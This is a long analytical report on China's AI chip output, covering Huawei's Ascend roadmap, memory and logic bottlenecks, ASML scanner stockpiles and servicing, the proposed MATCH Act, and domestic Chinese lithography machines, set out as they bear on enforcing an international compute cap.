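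Epoch AI calls the smuggling case implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price. It includes the case to show that even with the smuggled memory, Huawei would produce only 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

The 2030 figure is a rough estimate. Other analysts put China's DRAM capacity at up to 1.4 million wspm by the end of 2030, which would reduce the result to between 8 and 13 million H100e. Epoch AI also had to guess the 980's speed, and assumed 16 PFLOPS with 4-bit numbers. That would mean 8 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers if the ratio stayed the same as on the 950. Huawei has since announced a preliminary figure of 7.2 PFLOPS for 8-bit numbers, which would lower the estimate by another 10%.

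### Whether memory or logic limits output

Patel and colleagues think HBM is the bottleneck, and Epoch AI agrees, at least for the next few years. Liang and Li see the immediate constraint as SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity, which 15 Chinese chipmakers are competing for. Both views can be right because different chips need different memory. The 950PR uses ordinary DRAM, which is plentiful, so SMIC's wafers or packaging limit its production. It is also the chip that China's largest technology companies mainly wanted to buy in 2026, and Tom's Hardware expected even 750,000 of them to fall short of demand.

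For chips with HBM, the answer depends on SMIC's yield and capacity. CXMT and XMC should have about 33,000 wspm of HBM capacity at the end of 2026. If all of that capacity went into 950DTs, SMIC would need about 5,300 wspm to make the matching logic dies at a 35% yield, or 14,000 wspm at a 13% yield.

If SMIC has a capacity of 20,000 wspm and low yields, Huawei's phone chips take about 11,000 wspm and leave 9,000 for AI chips, so logic runs out before HBM does. At 45,000 wspm, HBM would be the limit even with the low yields. HBM is therefore the more likely limit, but Liang and Li's view would also hold for HBM chips if the most pessimistic estimates of SMIC's performance are right.

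Logic production could become the limit by 2030. If SMIC's next process is 20% denser and each transistor provides as much computing power as in the 950, making 12 to 18 million H100e would take between 80,000 and 120,000 wspm at a 35% yield. That is at least as much capacity as Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have in 2027. Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 therefore requires large expansions at both CXMT and either SMIC or Huawei's own fabs. Better chip designs would reduce the number of wafers needed.

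### How fast the chips are

The 950 has half the H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, and it is slower than its predecessor, the 910C, because it contains less silicon. Tom's Hardware nevertheless places the 950PR between the H100 and the newer H200, probably because the 950 can do 2 PFLOPS with 4-bit numbers, about the same as the H100 does with 8-bit numbers. The H100 has no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic. Many models can run in 4 bits with little loss of quality, but training usually needs more precision.

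Nvidia's B300 does 13.5 PFLOPS with 4-bit numbers, nearly seven times as much as the 950. Per dollar, it does about 3.4 times as much, if a B300 costs $40,000 and a 950DT $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes. At those prices, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* sets out the faster roadmap that Huawei published in September 2026. The table adds H100 equivalents (H100e) based on 8-bit speed.

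| Chip | Release | 8-bit PFLOPS | 4-bit PFLOPS | H100e | Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 144 GB | 4 |
| 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 1.0 | 288 GB | 9.6 |
| 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 1.0 | 192 GB | 2.4 |
| 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 1.8 | 288 GB | 14.4 |
| 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 3.6 | 384 GB | 38.4 |

Before this roadmap came out, Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead to grow to 17.5 times in 2027, based on 35 PFLOPS for Nvidia's Rubin and 2 PFLOPS for Huawei's 950. Against the 960DT, the lead would be about nine times. Epoch AI also expected the 970 to roughly match Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024. On the new figures, the 970 would slightly outperform the later B300 at 4-bit precision. Huawei's chips would still be years behind Nvidia's in 2028, but perhaps by less than the four years Epoch AI estimated.

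Most of the improvement is in 4-bit speed, which helps more with running models than with training them. A treaty would also have to specify which number format counts toward the cap, because the 960PR counts as 1 H100e if inspectors use its 8-bit speed and as 2 if they multiply its 4-bit speed by the bit length of the numbers.

The earlier launch of the 960DT is weak evidence that China can make such chips on its own. unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026) reports that a considerable share of the chip's HBM will come from Samsung and SK Hynix, and that Huawei has told some customers this. If that's true, either the stockpile or smuggling must be larger than Epoch AI assumes, or Huawei plans to make few 960DTs at first.

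### Clusters and software

Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2025 that it could get the results it wanted this way, according to The Japan Times. Connecting chips doesn't increase the number of H100e that Huawei produces, but it affects how much of that computing power a company can use for a single task.

The CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's system. Every chip in the CloudMatrix can communicate with every other at full speed, but the system draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's. Its successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can in principle link 8,192 chips. Huawei can't give all of them full-speed connections to each other, so it arranges them in racks of 64 and groups of 1,024. Data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested, so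 programmers have to keep most communication between nearby chips.

Huawei claimed that its Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's next system, but it would use 114 times as many chips. The one Huawei showed in July 2026 had only 1,024 chips. Huawei says the Atlas 950 is already in large-scale commercial use, but Tom's Hardware couldn't establish how big those systems are.

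Software can matter as much as the connections. According to Epoch AI, switching to a different program for running models raised one Nvidia system's output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second per chip. Huawei's software platform, CANN, is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

There is much better evidence that Ascend chips can run AI models than that they can train them. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, Huawei's systems could run it on the first day, and Alibaba and Tencent offered it within hours. But when DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

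That failure involved an older generation of Ascends. Huawei says that tests of the 950DT have gone well and that many Chinese developers will start training models on it in 2027, but no independent results confirm this yet. In theory, about 24,000 950DTs running at half their peak speed could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. At a quarter of peak speed, the same run would require about 48,000 chips.

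CANN should improve as more companies use it and report problems, as CUDA did. This is happening more slowly because Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them. If a cap cut off their supply of Nvidia chips, they would have to use Ascends, and Huawei would probably fix its software faster.

### LogicFolding

Huawei's long-term plan for making faster chips without EUV is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two logic dies and bonds one on top of the other. Signals can then travel a short distance between the dies instead of along a long wire across one die, so the chip can run faster or at a lower voltage. Hybrid bonding joins the dies' copper pads directly, without the solder bumps used in most HBM. Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post Moore semiconductor era* reports that the pads must be less than 2 micrometres apart and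 the dies must align to within 0.5 micrometres.

The first LogicFolding product is the Kirin 9050, a phone processor that Huawei launched in autumn 2026. Huawei says density rose from 155 million to 238 million transistors per mm², but it counts the transistors in both layers and divides by the area of one. SMIC still has to make the silicon for each layer, so LogicFolding doesn't increase the number of transistors per wafer.

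Some of the energy savings even require extra silicon. According to Global Times' *Huawei paper reveals denser Kirin 2026 chip consumes less energy*, the part of the chip that runs AI models uses 66% less power for the same number of operations per second. Its clock runs 63% slower, so it must do about 2.7 times as many operations in each cycle, which normally takes more circuits. This is a good trade for a phone, but a holdout short of wafers might prefer to run fewer circuits faster and use more electricity.

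Yield loss from stacking is a bigger problem for AI chips than for phone chips. At the defect density Epoch AI assumes, about half of stacks of two phone-sized dies would work, but fewer than 2% of stacks of two 800 mm² dies would. Manufacturers could avoid much of this loss by testing dies before bonding them, but that is difficult if each die contains only half of a circuit. Large AI chips also produce far more heat than phone chips, and a stack is harder to cool than a single die.

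Huawei therefore plans to use LogicFolding in several generations of phone chips before putting it in the Ascend 990 in 2030. A Huawei manager said the technique had worked better than expected and that tests of the 2027 phone chip had met their targets, according to DonanımHaber's *Huawei’nin yeni Kirin işlemcisi beklentileri aştı*. Huawei wants to reach 400 million transistors per mm² by 2031, which it compares to the density of a 1.4 nm process. Two layers at the density of its 2025 phone chip would give at most 310 million, so Huawei would need a third layer, a denser process, or both. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in 2028 on a 1.6 nm-class process.

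Huawei will present a paper on the folded phone chip in February 2027 at ISSCC, a major conference on chip design. Pravda.ru's *Плоский кремний отбрасывают в прошлое* reports that the chip has 32% more transistors in 17% less area. That would make it 59% denser, which is close to Huawei's earlier figure. However, these figures still come from Huawei and concern a small chip.

Another of its ISSCC papers may matter more for AI chips. The paper describes a custom form of HBM with five layers and 4,096 data lines, twice as many lines as HBM4, according to IT之家's *华为将在 ISSCC 2027 展示五层混合键合 HBM、逻辑芯片 3D 堆叠等先进技术* (2026). Huawei would bond whole wafers together, then cut them into stacks. This avoids handling thin individual dies, but bad dies end up in stacks with good ones. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, only 59% of five-layer stacks would have no bad dies. The manufacturer and the actual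 yield are unknown, so the paper doesn't yet show that Huawei has a new source of memory.

### Other Chinese designers

Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. If so, China's total in 2026 is about 1.1 million H100e, or nearly 5% of Nvidia's. The largest other designers include Alibaba, Baidu, Biren and Cambricon, whose chips are popular with ByteDance. Ma reports that another designer, MetaX, began mass-producing its C600 in May 2026 with an entirely Chinese manufacturing process.

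These companies compete with Huawei for the same logic and memory, so adding up their production plans would overstate what China can make. But estimates for Huawei alone leave out the inputs its rivals get. In Epoch AI's model for 2028, Huawei gets about 68% of Chinese HBM. If the others got as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei, China would make about 1.5 million H100e with its own HBM, including Huawei's 1 million.

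Few of these chips are likely to reach other countries soon. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company had no plans for large-scale exports of AI chips because it couldn't meet demand in China, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. He said limited sales to countries that urgently need them were possible.

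## Imported tools, spare parts and servicing

Chinese fabs make AI chips mostly on foreign machines, and they depend on foreign spare parts and chemicals. Countries enforcing a cap could refuse to sell China new machines, stop maintaining the ones it has, or cut off parts and chemicals. A ban on selling China more immersion scanners would hardly affect its AI chip output for several years, because it already owns far more than it needs to make those chips. Withdrawing parts and service would do more damage, but there is little evidence of how quickly that would happen.

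### How many scanners China has

The most detailed count is in *DUV Immersion Lithography*, a September 2026 report by the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*, the report estimates that Chinese-owned fabs imported about 343 ASML immersion scanners between 2012 and early 2026. About 270 were NXT:1980i machines, 28 were newer models and about 45 were older.

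These figures count imports, and nobody outside China knows how many of the machines still work. CTS doesn't subtract scanners that fabs have retired or re-exported. It also leaves out foreign-owned fabs in China, whose scanners a holdout government could seize.

Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* finds the total plausible but doubts some details. ASML has never sold a machine called the NXT:1980i, so the name probably covers both the 1980Di and the faster 1980Fi. CTS also estimates that Chinese fabs bought about 90 of these machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, which ASML's accounts can't confirm. The accounts show that ASML sold 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, so if CTS is right, China bought about 70% of them. They also show that China's share of ASML's system sales was unusually high in those years, at 41% and 33%,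 before falling to 14% in the second quarter of 2026.

The 70% figure has some support from Congress. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP's investigation of toolmakers' sales to China, found that most of ASML's immersion scanners went there. The Taipei Times (2025) gives the committee's figures as 70% in 2024 and 26% in 2022. The committee appears to have had sales data from the toolmakers, which would make it a better source than ASML's public accounts. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) also estimates 90 machines for 2024, but it applies the 70% share to ASML's total, so its estimate isn't independent evidence.

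Dutch export rules help explain the rush. The Netherlands began requiring licences for the newest immersion scanners in September 2023, and Chinese fabs bought the NXT:1980i instead. That model has needed a licence since September 2024, but the Dutch government still approves some sales. ASML attributes part of the 2024 peak to a backlog of older orders. Some of the machines may not be in use yet. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

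### How many wafers a scanner can process

The number of wafers that a fab can start each month with a given number of scanners is:

wafer starts = scanners × exposures per scanner per month / immersion exposures per wafer

Fedasiuk and Torres give the speed of a 1980Fi-type scanner as 275 to 330 wafers an hour. Running nonstop at 275 an hour, it would make 2.4 million exposures a year, or 200,000 a month. Real scanners stop for repairs and test wafers, and sometimes wait for other machines. Chinese fabs don't publish their uptime, so we assume a scanner achieves half that rate, or 100,000 exposures a month.

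The number of immersion exposures per wafer is also uncertain. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, a 7 nm-class chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen critical layers need two to four exposures each. Those layers alone would take 24 to 48 immersion exposures. Fabs can print many of the other layers on cheaper, non-immersion scanners, so 40 is a reasonable guess for the whole wafer. A deliberately cautious estimate is 116, which assumes that all 80 steps use immersion and that 12 of them need three extra exposures each.

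One scanner can therefore support about 2,500 wafer starts per month, or about 860 on the cautious assumption. The table shows how many scanners each level of production would need.

| Production of 7 nm-class and denser wafers | wspm | Scanners needed | Scanners needed (cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies for Huawei's 2026 Ascend 950s, middle yield | 4,400 | 2 | 6 |
| The same dies, low yield | 11,800 | 5 | 14 |
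| SMIC's capacity at the start of 2026, high estimate | 45,000 | 18 | 53 |
| SMIC's capacity in 2027, according to Patel and colleagues | 80,000 | 32 | 93 |
| China's reported target | 100,000 | 40 | 116 |

A real fab would need a few more scanners than this, so that one breakdown doesn't stop the line. Even so, making Huawei's main AI chip for 2026 takes at most about 5% of the scanners China has imported.

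CTS's own estimate supports this. CTS calculates that one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 Ascend 910Cs a year in a fab with enough of the other equipment. With 14 good dies per wafer and an 80% packaging yield, that would take about 1,500 wafers a month, which is between the two figures above.

For now, China has plenty of scanner time for multipatterning. If all 270 scanners made only logic dies for the 910C, they could make enough for 27 million 910Cs a year, or about 21 million H100e. That is close to Nvidia's entire output in 2026. China's actual output is about 1.1 million H100e, so factors other than the number of scanners must be limiting it. These include memory, the other machines in a fab, and the many other products that need scanner time.

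Memory would add little to the number of scanners needed. If an HBM wafer takes 20 immersion exposures (a guess based on DRAM having fewer layers than logic), the 100,000 wafers a month that CXMT might devote to HBM by the end of 2028 would occupy 20 scanners. CXMT could take most of these from its ordinary memory lines.

### Moving scanners to AI chips

A government that wanted more AI chips could take scanners from fabs that make chips for cars and appliances. If it moved 150 of them to 7 nm-class logic, they could process about 130,000 wafers a month even on the cautious assumption. To use the scanners fully, it would also need enough etching, deposition and inspection machines. Scanners are also delicate, and moving one means dismantling and recalibrating it, normally with the manufacturer's help.

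CTS describes ways around this. A fab can upgrade its existing line to make denser chips, or send half-finished wafers to another fab for the steps it can't do. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes two buildings joined by a bridge that carries wafers. One makes advanced logic and is under US sanctions, while the other can import tools because it officially makes only older chips.

A treaty that inspected only advanced fabs would miss this kind of sharing. Inspectors would have to track every immersion scanner, whatever its owner claims to make with it. Fedasiuk and Torres similarly want to base export controls on a machine's measurable properties, such as its alignment accuracy, instead of the buyer's stated purpose.

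New imports matter more in the long run. According to the introduction to *The Lithography Lever*, ChinaTalk's interview with Nick Brown of CTS, China could approach or match the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade if it keeps importing scanners at the recent rate. A ban on sales would make that much harder. But China would still have enough scanners to make many times more AI chips than it does today, as long as the scanners keep working.

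### What a scanner needs to keep working

An immersion scanner gets its light from an argon fluoride laser. The electrical discharges that produce the light gradually wear out the laser's chamber, so technicians have to refresh the gas regularly and eventually replace the chamber. Cymer, a Californian company that ASML owns, makes many of these lasers, and Gigaphoton of Japan is its main competitor. Zeiss makes the lenses, which last much longer than a laser chamber but would be very hard for anyone else to replace.

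The scanner also has to move each wafer quickly and place it to within a few nanometres. Its sensors and moving parts drift or wear, so engineers have to recalibrate them. Software corrects for small distortions in the lens and the wafer. If these corrections get worse, the scanner may still run at full speed but print patterns slightly out of place, which matters most for multipatterning.

Fedasiuk and Torres say that these machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site. The Netherlands and Japan still allow their companies to service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The American companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research can't do so.

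Chinese fabs have begun to do some of this work themselves. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* summarises a Financial Times report that SMIC and other fabs are upgrading ASML scanners with grey-market and reverse-engineered parts, partly to improve the scanners' alignment. Fedasiuk and Torres add that Chinese engineers have reportedly written their own software since December 2024, when the United States restricted programs that adapt scanners for multipatterning. Keeping a scanner running for years without ASML is harder than improving one that ASML still maintains, but these fabs would already have some relevant experience.

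### How fast output would fall without service

IO+ reports that yields at Chinese fabs would begin to degrade within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining their machines, but gives no source or calculation. Production could continue long after yields began to fall. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026) complains that neither the US government nor the press has addressed what would happen to China's roughly 350 scanners once ASML had to abandon them.

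The closest precedent is October 2022, when new US rules led American toolmakers to withdraw their engineers from advanced Chinese fabs. SMIC kept making 7 nm-class chips, added capacity, and later brought the denser N+3 process into production. Outsiders can't tell whether the withdrawal lowered yields for a time.

That experience probably makes a service ban on scanners look less harmful than it would be. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron stayed in China after 2022, and most of the machines that lost support were ones Chinese companies could copy. According to SemiWiki, the analyst Gregory Allen said in 2023 that China had copied an American etching tool so closely that the two machines could use the same spare parts. No Chinese company makes immersion scanners in comparable numbers, so ASML's scanners have no similar supply of parts.

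However, China could take parts from the scanners it doesn't need. If, purely for illustration, half of the remaining machines stopped working each year after ASML left, about 19 of China's 298 NXT:1980i and newer scanners would still work after four years. That is more than the 14 needed to make Huawei's 2026 Ascend 950s on the most cautious assumptions. A fab can also switch some machines off and save their laser chambers for later, since the chambers wear out mainly with use. Second-hand 1980Di machines, which Tom's Hardware says are easy to find, would be another source of parts.

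Growth would suffer much sooner. Under the same assumption, China would fall during the second year below the 116 scanners that the cautious estimate requires for 100,000 wafers a month. By the end of the third year, it would fall below the 40 that the central estimate requires for the same output, and it would have given up most of its production of phone, car and memory chips. A service ban would therefore greatly limit how large a holdout's AI chip industry could become, but a government willing to give up other chips could probably keep a small one going for years.

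This plan could fail if every scanner's alignment became less accurate at about the same rate. The fab would then have plenty of working machines but none accurate enough for the tightest layers. It might have to go back from N+3 to N+2, or to designs with more space between features.

### The MATCH Act

A US bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would test some of this in practice. Members of both parties introduced it in the House and the Senate in April 2026. It covers components as well as complete machines (U.S. House of Representatives, *MATCH Act*, 2026).

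Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* sets out the main provisions of the House bill as introduced:

- Nobody could sell immersion scanners or cryogenic etching tools (which etch deep holes at very low temperatures) to any buyer in China, even for older kinds of chips.
- Every fab belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT or YMTC would face strict limits on equipment, servicing and technical support.

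Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. If they refused, the United States would use its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Fedasiuk and Torres think this rule could cover ASML's scanners because the scanners contain parts from companies such as Cymer.

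The Senate version allows one extension of up to 90 days, as Zhang reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026). After that, companies would need a licence even to repair machines or update software at the designated fabs, and the US government would normally refuse it.

The bill had not become law by late November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Its supporters have since tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. @lithos_graphein describes it as already part of the Senate's version, and a spokeswoman for one of its sponsors told Zhang she expected the defence bill to include it. If it became law at the end of December, the deadline for allies would be the end of May 2027, or late August with the extension, which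 would give China at least five months to stock up on parts.

Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, says China can't make its own chips without these tools. That is probably true of advanced chips, but China already has the tools. The servicing provisions would therefore affect its output sooner than the ban on new sales would.

The Dutch government calls the MATCH Act's reach beyond US borders "unacceptable" and is lobbying against the bill. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, with only $1 billion to $1.5 billion of that from servicing. China could also retaliate by restricting raw materials, and under new decrees it could punish foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions.

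Opponents also argue that the bill would backfire. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, thinks it would speed up China's development of competing machines, and critics cited by IO+ expect Chinese companies to take apart and copy the scanners they have. Chinese companies already have strong reasons to do that, and Allen said in 2023 that he knew of no foreign chipmaking machine in China that a Chinese company wasn't trying to reverse engineer. The bill would probably bring those efforts more money and customers, since fabs that can buy from ASML have little reason to accept a worse machine.

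If allies stop servicing China's chipmaking machines before a treaty exists, they can no longer offer continued service in return for China's signature, and China starts learning to manage without them sooner. If they wait, China may use the time to buy spare parts. Stopping early seems less risky, because allies could still offer to restore service later, while parts bought now would keep machines running through the first years of any cap.

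### Other machines and materials

Scanners are only one of the imports Chinese fabs need. The table lists the main ones, roughly in order of how soon a complete cut-off would reduce AI chip output. The timings are rough judgements, except IO+'s figure for scanners.

| Import | Chinese alternatives | Likely effect of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist for immersion scanners | Under 1% of the market | Production stops within months, when stocks run out or expire |
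| Scanner parts and service | Some copied and grey-market parts | Yields may start to fall after 12–18 months |
| Machines for stacking HBM | Incomplete | Existing lines continue, but expansion slows at once |
| Inspection machines | Weak | Yields improve more slowly |
| Etching and deposition machines | Strong and improving | Some delay to new fabs |
| Chip design software | Good enough for several Huawei phone chips | New designs take longer |
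| New immersion scanners | About five machines planned for 2026 | Little effect for several years |

China has made the most progress in etching and deposition, both of which multipatterning uses heavily. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell KLA in these two areas. This shows little, because KLA mainly makes inspection machines. A comparison with Applied Materials or Lam Research would be more informative. CSET's *China lags in chip lithography, influential DC think tank says* also reports that China has made progress in some tools, but it quotes CSET analysts Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen, who still consider lithography the critical chokepoint.

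Progress against official targets has also been uneven. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists Made in China 2025 goals for Chinese companies to supply 30% of the equipment for 20–14 nm processes and to make immersion scanners, both before 2025. Low-volume production of those scanners began only in 2026.

Inspection machines find defects and measure whether layers line up. A fab that loses access to new ones can keep using the old ones, as Chinese fabs have done without KLA's engineers since 2022. But when the fab introduces a new process, the fab's engineers will take longer to find out why dies fail. That would be a particular problem for N+3 and its successors.

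HBM is the only part of the supply chain where a ban on new machines would work quickly, because CXMT is short of equipment for making and stacking HBM dies, not scanners. Much of this equipment comes from Japan, South Korea and the United States. The MATCH Act's controls on cryogenic etching tools matter less here, since those tools are mainly used to make flash memory. The limits on everything CXMT buys would matter more, provided other countries joined in.

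Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating a fab needs to print any chip, would probably run out first. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the kind that immersion scanners use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Japanese companies make most of the rest. Resist typically expires within about a year even in cold storage, so a holdout can't stockpile a decade's supply, as it might with spare parts.

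China's small share of the resist market may make this weakness look worse than it is. Fabs avoid changing resists because each change means retuning the process, so a Chinese resist could be usable and still have hardly any customers. A fab with no alternative would accept a worse resist and lose some yield.

The amounts of resist are also small enough to smuggle. At 2 millilitres per coating, a typical amount for a 300 mm wafer, 11,800 wafers a month with 40 immersion exposures each would need about 940 litres. A holdout that reserved its resist for AI chips could meet that need with a few pallets a month. Countries enforcing a cap would have to persuade a handful of Japanese chemical companies, and everyone who buys from them, to account for very small quantities.

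## Chinese-made lithography machines

ASML's scanners print all the advanced chips that China makes. If a holdout lost ASML's parts and service, its fleet would shrink unless Chinese companies could replace the scanners that wore out. Chinese EUV scanners would also save the holdout much of the work of multipatterning. A state-owned company in Shanghai has begun making immersion scanners in small numbers, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built an EUV prototype, but nobody has published evidence that either machine can make chips at a useful rate.

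### What a production scanner has to do

A scanner exposes a wafer one field at a time. Each field is a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 mm, and a 300 mm wafer has nearly 100 of them. For each field, the scanner sweeps a narrow strip of light across the mask while the mask and the wafer move in opposite directions. ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour, or about 11 seconds per wafer and just over a tenth of a second per field.

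The lens has to print equally well across the whole field. It contains a long column of glass elements, and small flaws in any of them can blur the image or shift parts of it by a few nanometres. The glass also warms up as it absorbs some of the light. This changes the image slightly, so the scanner has to keep correcting for it.

The stages that carry the mask and the wafer must accelerate hard and still keep overlay error to about 2.5 nm. The water under the lens has to keep up with the moving wafer without forming bubbles or leaving drops, since either can ruin a die. Most production scanners have two wafer stages so they can measure one wafer while exposing another. IT之家 reports that this raises output by about 35%.

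A prototype can succeed by printing one good pattern after days of adjustment by engineers, but a production scanner has to print thousands of wafers a day for years with few stops. In July 2026, JP Morgan's analysts said that what matters for China's new machines is yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

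The machines also have to match each other, which is difficult because every lens distorts the image differently. A company that has built one good scanner still has to learn how to build many that behave alike.

A holdout could make up for slow or unreliable scanners by using more of them. Poor overlay is harder to work around, because the extra machines would misplace patterns too. But only about a dozen layers of a 7 nm-class chip need the most precise printing, so a fab could still use inaccurate Chinese scanners for some of the other layers and save its ASML scanners for those dozen.

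### From SMEE to Aishengna

SMEE, founded in 2002, was for years China's main hope of making its own scanners. Tom's Hardware describes its most advanced product as the SSA600, which uses 193 nm light without water to make 90 nm-class chips. In 2023 SMEE announced an immersion scanner for 28 nm-class chips, the SSA/800, but no fab has put one to use. State media reported that SMEE had developed the SSA/800, then deleted the report.

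An anonymous industry expert quoted in The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов* (2026) says SMEE has been promising a 28 nm machine "in half a year" for about ten years. The expert also cites a rumour that SMEE's 90 nm machine worked so badly that Chinese fabs kept buying from ASML.

Companies linked to Huawei then made faster progress. SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker in Shenzhen, showed about 30 kinds of chipmaking machine at a trade fair in March 2025. Its affiliate Yuliangsheng, founded in Shanghai in 2022, built an immersion scanner codenamed Mount Everest. SMIC had begun testing it by September 2025 and aimed to use it on production lines from 2027. Yuliangsheng had reportedly sent three machines to fabs by the end of 2025, but this is unconfirmed.

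The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in 2008. ASML has more than halved the overlay error of its immersion scanners since then, so a machine that only matched the 1950i would be noticeably less accurate than most of the scanners Chinese fabs already own.

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners. The company planned about five for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first customers. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group.

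Aishengna has no website and has said nothing publicly about its work. Corporate records show that it was established in August 2023, has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) and shares an address with Yuliangsheng. Reuters's source said Aishengna had taken in teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE. One of Aishengna's two state-owned shareholders is Shanghai Electric Holding, whose group also includes SMEE, so the two companies already had ties.

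The machine can reportedly print 28 nm-class chips with single exposures and 7 nm-class chips with multipatterning. The tightest wires in 28 nm-class chips are about 90 nm apart, which is well within what one immersion exposure can print. The 7 nm claim is plausible in principle, since SMIC uses the same method on ASML's machines. But it depends on overlay, and Aishengna hasn't disclosed the machine's overlay or throughput. Reuters's source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

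Twenty-five machines would be few compared with the roughly 130 immersion scanners ASML sells each year, but they could still matter to a cap. If they worked as well as ASML's, they could print the logic dies for all of Huawei's 2026 Ascend 950s, even on the most cautious assumptions about yield and scanner time. At half the speed and half the uptime, they would do the work of about six ASML machines. That would still be enough unless SMIC's yields were low and each wafer also needed far more immersion exposures than seems likely.

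Most of the components in Aishengna's scanner are Chinese, but some critical ones come from Japan, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, which relays details from The Information. Delays at Chinese suppliers limited production in 2026. Japan could stop selling its parts, so the scanner doesn't yet free China from foreign suppliers. Aishengna could stockpile those parts first, and it would need far fewer for 20 machines a year than ASML needs for 130.

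### Deliveries and tests since July 2026

Reports disagree about whether the first machines have reached fabs. On 29 July, Reuters still expected deliveries later in the year. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines. On 5 November, 中财网's *国产DUV光刻机量产突破 28nm设备加速替代* (2026) still described those five deliveries as a forecast. The November article may have repeated the July reports, so it doesn't refute DIGITIMES, but no second source has confirmed the deliveries.

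No fab has published results from the machines. This isn't a sign of failure yet, because qualifying a new scanner for production can take many months and SMIC was aiming for 2027. Even a scanner that prints well in tests may need changes before a fab uses it to make customers' wafers.

Aishengna will have customers even if its machines are mediocre, because Chinese fabs have had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies since the end of 2025. China's semiconductor industry association says that domestic companies supplied 35% of fabs' equipment purchases in 2025 but only 18% of lithography equipment, mostly machines for older chips and packaging. A brokerage report cited by 中财网 puts the domestic share of all equipment at 13.6%, so the two sources probably count it differently.

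ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in October 2026 that the likelihood of major Chinese competition was "still pretty low", according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*. Global Times' *ASML chief warns tighter China restrictions would speed rival tools* reports that he had warned in May that tighter export controls would push China to develop rival machines faster. He may believe both, but the first statement reassures ASML's shareholders and the second helps it keep selling to China. He was also talking about commercial competition, whereas a country holding out against the cap would need only a few dozen usable machines for its own fabs and wouldn't need foreign customers.

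### SMEE's dry scanners

In November 2026, SMEE showed a model of a new family of scanners at a Shanghai trade fair. These are dry scanners, with air between the lens and the wafer, and they are much less capable than Aishengna's. They use 365 nm or 248 nm light, which fabs use mainly for older chips and for the less detailed layers of advanced ones.

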